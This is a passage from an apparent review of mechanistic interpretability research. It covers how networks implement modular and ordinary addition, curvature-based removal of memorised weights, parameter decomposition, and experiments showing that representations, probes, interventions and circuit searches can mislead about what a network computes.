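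Accuracy would have been a poor guide to what the network was learning. It memorised the training pairs during about the first 1,400 passes through the training data. The circuit for addition formed over the next 8,000 passes, but the loss on both training and test pairs hardly moved. Other measures revealed the change. For example, the researchers measured the training loss with the five frequencies removed, and it rose as the network came to depend on the circuit.

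Test loss dropped sharply only afterwards, as the memorised solution faded. The training method kept shrinking the weights, which favours the more compact solution. So for a long time the weights contained much of the mechanism for addition while the network still failed on new pairs. Failure on new content is therefore weaker evidence against a rule than it seems, since a memorised solution may be interfering.

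### The same rule in different circuits

Some one-layer transformers add using a different algorithm, which researchers call the Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock that Nanda and colleagues found. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings alone can produce a different circuit, but proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies these circuits. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition in a model that generates images, so the approach isn't confined to transformers that read symbols.

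Two networks can therefore implement the same rule with different weights. A researcher who fails to find the Clock algorithm in a network cannot conclude that the network has no rule, because it may use the Pizza algorithm instead.

Multiplication is a clearer example of this danger. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the method of analysis. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. When the paper's analysis arranged the numbers by these exponents, a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into clear groups.

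The orderly structure was present from the start, but researchers could see it only with the right mathematics, which already existed for modular arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a network should arrange sentences so that argument substitution becomes simple.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, set a stricter standard of proof. They require researchers to verify both the algorithm and the circuit that implements it, including edge cases, with no known failure modes. They report that a transformer trained on ordinary whole-number addition meets this standard. Edge cases matter here because random tests would seldom include a sum like 99,999 + 1, where the carry runs through every digit.

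### Heuristics or rotation in language models

These networks learned only arithmetic. A language model learns arithmetic from general text along with everything else, and researchers disagree about what it learns.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of Llama3-8B were enough to produce most of its correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron responds to "226 − 68 =" because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range.

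Several such patterns can together single out an answer. Suppose a second neuron favours results ending in 8, a third favours results between 140 and 160, and each of the three neurons adds one point to the results it favours. Then 158 gets three points, while 168 and 150 get two each. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

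To test the account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems that fit the heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that fit the same problem had a much larger effect. These results show that the heuristics contribute to the answers. The heuristics are not a list of individual sums, because there are about 500,000 sums with a result of at most 1,000 and the circuit for addition uses only about 3,200 neurons.

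By contrast, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number roughly as a helix, which combines a line for its size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices of both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this to be a form of the Clock algorithm.

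Their evidence for the helical representation is strong. When they patched the original vector for the first number into a run with a different number, the score of the correct answer rose by 8.34. Patching in a helix fitted to that vector raised the score by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

The evidence for the algorithm is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and only hypothesise that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network. The helix for the sum was also less important in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, even though Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

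*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's study of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. An online review with the same title describes the model's addition as a set of learned heuristics, with features that work like a lookup table. One feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

That account depends on a method that replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a more readable component trained to imitate them, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing*. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small network whose true computation is known, that such a component can represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations. If Claude first computed 6 + 9 = 15 and then took the last digit, 5, the component could show a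 direct link from 6 and 9 to 5.

### Where the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, so different choices of model can't explain the whole disagreement. Part of it comes from describing the same neurons in different ways. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' account, while in Kantamneni and Tegmark's it reads one position on a circle that repeats every ten units. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron as a heuristic if its activity overlaps enough with a pattern they defined in advance, so their classification can't rule out a rotation in earlier layers.

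The conflict is over how the model gets from the two inputs to the sum. For 36 + 59, a table of last digits has an entry for 6 and 9 that gives 5. Turning a dial with ten marks from 0 by 6 marks and then by 9 also gives 5. The table needs a separate entry for each pair of digits, while the rotation handles every pair in the same way.

Selective damage could show whether a model adds with a lookup table or a rotation. If researchers disabled whatever the model uses to combine 6 and 9, a table would still work for 7 and 8, but a rotation would probably fail on both. Switching off the neurons for one heuristic mostly affects the problems that heuristic matches, which favours separate parts. This isn't conclusive, because those neurons may only read out a sum that a rotation has already computed.

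Many heuristics can amount to a rule if together they determine the right answer in every case. Suppose one part of a model always finds the last digit of a sum and another always finds which group of ten the sum falls in. For 36 + 59, the first part gives a last digit of 5 and the second gives the range 90 to 99, so the answer must be 95. A model that did this for all numbers would be adding just as much as a person who carries digits. The small network that adds modulo 113 also combines partial answers, five in its case, none of which determines the result alone.

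Llama3-8B doesn't meet this condition. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons than problems it got right, but that these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some neurons also fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern. The heuristics approximate addition but don't guarantee it. They are still more general than a table of answers, so the model seems to do something between memorising answers and following a rule.

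### Removing weights with low curvature

Another approach is to start with the weights and identify which ones many inputs share. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in some direction.

The loss on a memorised example is sensitive to weight changes in a few directions, but these directions differ between examples. If the loss on each of 100 examples has a curvature of 1 in a shared direction, the average curvature in that direction is 1. If one memorised example has a curvature of 10 in a direction no other example uses, the average there is only 0.1. Low average curvature across a dataset therefore tends to indicate weights with specialised uses.

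The full set of curvatures is too large to compute for a language model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, it works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model and record the activations a that enter W and the gradients g at its output.
2. Average aaᵀ and ggᵀ over the tokens, and find the main directions v and u of these two averages, with strengths μ and λ.
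3. Divide W into components, one for each pair of directions. The component for u and v has size uᵀWv and an estimated curvature of λμ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

If λ is 4 or 1 and μ is 3 or 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the total preserves only the first component and removes the others, however large their weights are.

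The researchers applied this 60% threshold to two matrices in each of three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B. The table gives the model's scores in percent:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting memorised historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Factual questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
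| Factual questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Puzzles about who tells the truth | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Ordering five objects from clues | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Judging whether arguments are valid | 54.0 | 52.0 |

Recitation of training text nearly disappeared, and arithmetic and factual recall got worse, but performance on most logical tasks held up. Recitation also fell in OLMo-2 1B, from 98.5% to 2.8%, but the detailed reasoning results come from the 7B model.

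The damage can be quite specific. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It still used the right operation but could no longer carry it out reliably.

### What survived the edit

Curvature reflects how widely the training text uses a direction, so it can't establish that logical reasoning uses general rules and arithmetic uses memorised material. A precise rule for addition would also have low average curvature if only a small part of the text required it. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they removed might contain sophisticated structure, and they leave open whether arithmetic relies on heuristics or on something like the Clock.

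Logic may also have survived because the edit didn't change the weights that perform it. The edit left the attention layers and most of the feed-forward layers untouched. Nikankin and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers perform most of the computation in arithmetic, whereas the mechanisms described earlier for completing abstract patterns and syllogisms depend heavily on attention heads. Applying a comparable edit to the attention layers would test this explanation.

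The task on valid arguments is the most relevant to inference rules, but its result is the least informative. Guessing between its two possible answers would score about 50%, and the model started at 54%, so it had almost no ability to lose.

A higher score also does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Merullo and colleagues give "False or not (True) and False" as an example of improvement, which the edited model correctly evaluated as False. But both the original and edited models wrongly claimed in their steps that "False or not (True)" is True. The edited model then joined this result to the final "False" with "and", as the expression does, while the original used "or". Anything joined to "False" by "and" is False, so the edited model got the right answer despite its earlier mistake.

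Curvature seems more reliable for groups of examples than for single ones. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) used curvature with respect to inputs instead of weights. This measure could indicate when an image model had begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image the training data contained.

### Dividing weights into components

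Unlike curvature, which sorts weights by how widely a model uses them, parameter decomposition is meant to sort them by what they do. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in 2025. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes APD as dividing a trained network into components that add up to the original weights, and training them so that only a few are active on each example.

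A small matrix shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. There are many ways to divide its weights into two parts, including these:

| Division | First part | Second part | Outputs of the parts for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By function | [2, 0; 0, 0] | [0, 0; 0, 3] | (2, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Mixed | [1, 1.5; 1, 1.5] | [1, −1.5; −1, 1.5] | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |

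(Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.) Both divisions add up to the same weights and produce the same total output, (2, 0). For this input, the second part of the first division could be removed without changing the output, while the other division needs both parts. APD would select the first division, which matches the two things the layer does.

A 2025 successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses simpler components and learns which ones are needed for each input. It tests this by removing the supposedly unneeded components in random combinations and by random amounts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test harder by choosing the removals that do the most damage. If two components add 5 and −5 to a score, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. With many such components, the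 effects of random removals may largely cancel out, while deliberately chosen removals can show that the model depends on those components.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the components have recognisable roles, and those in attention layers usually span several heads. One pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also traced how components lead the model to predict "his" or "her" and to close brackets. They changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

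These mechanisms process language but are far from drawing a conclusion from premises. A model this small may not reason well enough to contain a general mechanism for inference. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) studies a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B. Since a matrix can be divided in many ways, the paper ties each component to the activation features it reads or writes. It uses this method to recover mechanisms for a well-known task, completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

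### From arithmetic to inference in language

The modular addition network shows that ordinary training can put a general rule into weights, but not that training on text does this for inference rules. Even for addition, which has an exact rule, some evidence on language models points to a common rotation and some to a collection of heuristics. There is little reason to expect a single mechanism for argument substitution, whose correct use sometimes depends on content, as with bread and flour.

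Arithmetic also leaves out the main difficulty in this subject, which is that a conclusion can follow from the premises and still be false. Without the sum, 12 is no more believable than 13, but "penguins can fly" is false whatever the premises. Studying a network for addition therefore can't show whether a mechanism would still determine the answer when the model has learned that the conclusion is false.

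Sentences are harder to analyse in other ways too. A number in the small network is a single token from a list of 113, but a term such as "a scar on the knee" has several tokens and can be worded differently in the two premises. Researchers can test every sum modulo 113, but they can't test every possible pair of premises. They also can't replace a network's neurons with the correct formula for substitution, because they don't know what that formula would look like in the network's vectors.

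The method of proof is easier to transfer than the findings. For substitution, researchers would first need to identify the weights that carry it out. They could then replace that computation with an explicit procedure and check whether the model still draws the same conclusions from invented words and from premises with unbelievable conclusions. Removing the weights should disrupt substitution but leave other kinds of inference largely intact. The research on circuits for syllogisms and abstract patterns in the previous section meets parts of this test, but it identifies components and the information they carry without deriving the full calculation from the weights.

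## Experiments on when representations mislead about computation

Nobody has yet worked out from a language model's weights how it applies an inference rule, so researchers mostly judge what such a model computes from its representations. To find out how reliable this is, they can train a network on functions of their own choosing and check whether the usual analyses recover them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, did this with a small network that receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes two features:

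- The easy feature is the value of one particular input.
- The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if the four inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the hard feature is 1. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. The network has a separate output for each feature, and after training both outputs were correct on all the held-out examples.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the penultimate layer, the last before the answers, each feature explained. They predicted each unit's activation from the feature's value and compared the prediction errors with the total variance. According to a 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%.

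For a feature that is 0 and 1 equally often, the variance explained is a quarter of the squared distance between the average vectors for the feature's two values. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means the easy feature shifts the average vector about 3.2 (√10) times as far as the hard one.

The network uses both shifts. Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of each shift and could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test example without changing any answer about the other feature, except when they made extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. Flipping the hard feature required a smaller change, as expected from its smaller variance.

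### Why the easy feature dominates

One cause is the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance this feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap in variance explained between the two but did not eliminate it.

Another cause is that a network can represent a hard feature in several ways. A simpler relative of the hard feature is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs X and Y is 1. One network might compute it with a unit for "X or Y" and a unit for "not both", and another with units for "X without Y" and "Y without X":

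| X, Y | XOR | "X or Y", "not both" | "X without Y", "Y without X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

These units serve only to compute XOR, yet the value of XOR explains a third of their variance in both networks, because the units also differ between inputs that have the same XOR. The distances between the vectors in one network correlate at −0.79 with those in the other, even though the two networks compute the same function. No transformation can turn either set of vectors into the other, because each network gives the same vector to two inputs that the other network distinguishes.

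To allow for such differences, Lampinen and colleagues gave each pattern of the hard feature's inputs its own label (16 for four inputs) and measured how much variance the labels explained together. The gap stayed large when the network learned both features at once. It disappeared when the researchers counted all the patterns and also trained the network on the hard feature first.

Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. The researchers point out that common features receive more training updates, but part of the effect follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that is present in a share p of the examples and shifts the average vector by a distance d explains a variance of p(1 − p)d². This is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one, so the rare one would explain only about a third as much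 even if the shifts were equally large.

Some networks were exceptions, and represented the harder feature more strongly than the easier one. The difference was slightly in the hard feature's favour with one popular training method and a moderate amount of dropout. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although it learned colour more easily.

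### Rules that a plot can miss

In a plot of the first two principal components, the vectors form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has almost no visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into later components. A researcher who saw only the plot might conclude that the network computed just the easy feature.

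Similarity analysis had the same weakness. Two networks trained on the same hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance and ordinary distance gave similar results.

The similarity these analyses detected is real, but it does not show that the network computes only the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network that computes both features resembles one that computes only the easy feature because the two share part of their computation. The easy feature also affects later learning. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the network's vectors, using labels that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature if the predictions were highly reliable.

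Wording may well be the easier feature for a reasoning model. A network can detect "scar" from a single token, much as it can read the easy feature from a single input. Detecting that argument substitution applies is more like detecting the hard feature, because the network has to compare terms across two premises. If wording is easier or more frequent, a network's vectors could cluster by topic even though it applies a rule to every argument.

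This is extrapolated from experiments on other tasks, and nobody has demonstrated it for inference types. Still, it is another reason to doubt the claim discussed earlier that an autoencoder without rule clusters must have memorised combinations of words. Missing clusters don't prove that the rule is absent, though they don't make its presence more likely either.

A single model could seem to represent mainly form or mainly content, depending on which layer a researcher plots. Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers to classify grammar-generated English sentences by structure, nouns and other properties. Sentence structure explained the most variance in the last layer of the encoder, but the identity of the nouns explained the most just before the decoder's output.

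### Information that a network does not use

The opposite error is to find information in a representation and assume that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy warned against this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), which showed that models trained to judge inferences can encode linguistic properties that the task doesn't require. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from representations and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property affected behaviour.

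In the later experiment on easy and hard features, Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy before any training. The network had not yet learned to use this information in its answers.

Even a trained network can carry a lot of unused information. Lampinen and colleagues note that the two answers in this experiment depend on only two directions in the penultimate layer, so variation in the other directions can't affect them. A probe trained on those other directions might decode a property very accurately, even though the information there has no effect on the output.

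Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe an even simpler case. They add a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. If its incoming weights made it detect the word "and", a probe could use it to tell conjunctions from substitutions, but deleting the neuron would change none of the network's conclusions.

### The same function with different vectors

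Braun and colleagues' main result concerns networks with two linear layers. The weights W₁ turn an input x into the hidden vector W₁x, and the weights W₂ turn that into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged.

Take a network that adds two numbers. Its first layer copies them, and its second layer has weights 1 and 1. Now let Q multiply the second hidden number by 10, and change the second layer's weights to 1 and 0.1 to compensate:

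| Input | Original hidden vector | Rescaled hidden vector | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 10) | 4 |
| (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 20) | 5 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | 2 |

In the original network, the vector for (3, 1) is closer to the vector for (3, 2), at a distance of 1, than to the vector for (1, 1), at a distance of 2. In the rescaled network, those distances are 10 and 2, so the vector for (1, 1) is closer. If the first number stood for topic and the second for inference type, this rescaling could change a plot from clusters by topic to clusters by type without changing any of the network's answers.

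Two networks can also have the same hidden vectors but compute different functions. Changing the original network's second-layer weights to 1 and −1 makes it subtract instead of add. Its hidden vectors stay the same, so only the weights show which operation it performs.

Nonlinear networks have this freedom too. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden vectors for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

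They also worked out what would make representations more informative. In some solutions, the pattern of similarities between hidden vectors depends entirely on the training data, so it says something about the task. Good performance on new data doesn't require a solution of this kind, and neither does tolerance of noisy inputs. Tolerance of noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises with

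‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the three inputs in the table are the training data, this is 25 + 2 = 27 for the original network and about 619 + 1 = 620 for the rescaled one. A network that had to work with noisy weights would therefore do much better with the original solution. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect, which could explain why separately trained systems often develop similar representations.

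### Computing on encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to illustrate how far a representation's format can differ from the computation it supports. This kind of encryption allows someone to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. One method, which van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues published in 2010, works with ordinary whole numbers. In a miniature version, the secret key is 101, and the encrypted form of a bit m (0 or 1) is

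m + 2r + 101q,

where r is a small random number and q is any random whole number. To decrypt the result, the holder of the key divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder. An even remainder means 0 and an odd one means 1. Here are four encrypted bits:

| Bit | r | q | Encrypted number | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 714 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 407 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 509 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 312 | 9 |

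Neither the size of an encrypted number nor whether it is even reveals the bit. But someone without the key can add the four numbers to get 1,942. The key holder divides this sum by 101, finds a remainder of 23, and decrypts it as 1. The 1 correctly indicates that an odd number of the bits are 1. Whether that number is odd is the hard feature from the earlier experiment.

Multiplication also works. The product of 714 and 407 is 290,598, which leaves a remainder of 21 and so decrypts to 1, the result of "1 and 1". Together, addition and multiplication can build any logical function, provided the remainders don't grow past 101. Full-scale methods use huge keys and include a step that keeps the remainders from growing too large.

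Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can carry out a rule exactly without representing anything in a format that a simple probe could read. It doesn't show that trained networks use such unreadable formats, because people designed the encryption to resist reading and ordinary training doesn't optimize for that. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that practical constraints like this may push networks towards simpler formats.

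So far, the evidence from language models fits that suggestion. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causally relevant variable nonlinearly, though it cites small networks trained to repeat sequences that do use nonlinear representations. However, most researchers search for such variables with linear methods, which would tend to miss nonlinear representations.

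### The limits of intervention

Interventions can help because they test whether a network uses what a probe can read. They worked well on the easy and hard features, but the researchers already knew that the hard feature existed and could calculate its direction. Researchers usually have to find candidate features first, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that they use methods such as principal component analysis, clustering and regression to do this. These methods favour features with high variance, so an experiment may confirm that a model uses content but never test the direction that encodes the rule.

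A strong intervention on one mechanism can also hide another. Suppose a model adds a rule component and a content component, and answers "valid" if the sum is above 0. The rule component is 2 for a valid argument and −2 for an invalid one, and the content component is 1 for a believable conclusion and −1 for an unbelievable one. The rule therefore determines every answer. But if a researcher adds 5 to the content component, every answer becomes "valid", and subtracting 5 makes every answer "invalid", so content appears to control the model. Swapping the content components of two ordinary arguments would not change either answer, because each component would still be 1 or −1.

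Removing a component can also mislead researchers, because other components may compensate for it. GPT-2 has backup attention heads that do little until researchers remove the heads that normally supply a name. The backups then take over. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe this and a related phenomenon called the hydra effect in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. A model's behaviour may therefore change little even if the model normally relies on the removed component. For the same reason, a negative result in amnesic probing doesn't prove that the model normally ignores the removed property.

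Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the known mechanisms account for all of it. In their small network, a researcher would soon notice that the easy feature explains only one of the two answers. For a reasoning model, the researcher would have to test arguments with invented words and unbelievable conclusions, and look for correct answers that the known mechanisms can't explain. This is much harder with a language model because there are so many possible arguments.

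### Whether an explanation is unique

Several explanations of the same network can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations, such as "and" and "or".

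Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. In other experiments, the number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network but fell as a network learned more tasks, up to four. These totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because the researchers count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. Even so, more than one explanation can pass their tests.

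They acknowledge that results from such small networks may not apply to language models. Chen and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2, on the earlier task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They searched for one subnetwork that could do this and then for another that shared as few connections with it as possible:

| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|
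| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy by itself | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The subnetworks share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those that either uses. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task in normal operation, and that the backup heads are not the explanation. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because each subnetwork does the task alone only when the researchers zero out over 95% of the model's connections. Connections that do the task in this artificial state, as in others, may contribute little on ordinary text.

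Different circuits may also be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, varying how common the tokens were. The input contained a sequence such as "A B C D", and the model later had to complete "A B C" with D. The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, but those extracted for one frequency group generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

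They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table when given another. Using the method, they found that the two behaviours used different circuits, which worked differently. This control is especially relevant to inference rules because it separates a general operation from stored answers within one model.

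Other results are harder to reconcile with a single mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits obtained through different reasonable choices of analysis. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but their functional agreement was close to chance (0.0146, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested pairs of circuits for variants of the same task, which included changes in syntax such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. A model might likewise handle argument substitution with several mechanisms that each work for some sentence forms.

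The size of the units also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, were consistent across examples of a task, but removing them damaged other tasks as much as the original task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples. A search for a substitution circuit might therefore find heads that serve many kinds of inference, or neurons that serve only a few substitutions.

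Some of the variation comes from the search itself. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuit a search finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also reports unstable circuits, but notes that its measures weight all connections equally and so might miss a stable core.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found a more basic problem with a popular kind of intervention. In this intervention, a researcher first proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable. For the sentence about Mary and John, the variable might record which name is repeated. A learned map then converts the model's vectors into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between two sentences, converts the result back into vectors, and checks whether the model's answers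 change as the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The main assumptions are that the vectors preserve all the information in the input and that every possible answer has a vector that produces it. The map can then recover both sentences from their vectors, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and select a vector that produces that answer. The fit depends on a computation in the map that the network itself need not perform.

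The problem also appears in practice. With complex maps, the method reached 100% accuracy on the name task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. But when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. Testing on new vocabulary therefore helps expose false matches as well as memorised answers.

Linear maps were more informative, as their accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely during training. Simpler maps also became sufficient as training went on, which supports the idea that learning tends to produce readable formats. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this reason, but say they can't justify the preference formally. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also create false links. In one test, a map made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled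 whether its verb was singular or plural.

Whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a network. Someone who only wants to reduce a content effect could use any circuit that does so reliably and without harmful side effects.

Predicting how a model will handle new arguments is harder. All the explanations of the XOR network predict the same outputs for its four possible inputs, so prediction doesn't depend on which one is right. Two explanations of a reasoning model may differ only on untested cases, as addition and quaddition do. For example, one may be that the model finds the term the premises share, and the other that it relies on that term's usual position. Researchers could test these explanations by moving the shared term to an unusual position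 and checking whether the model still draws the right conclusion.
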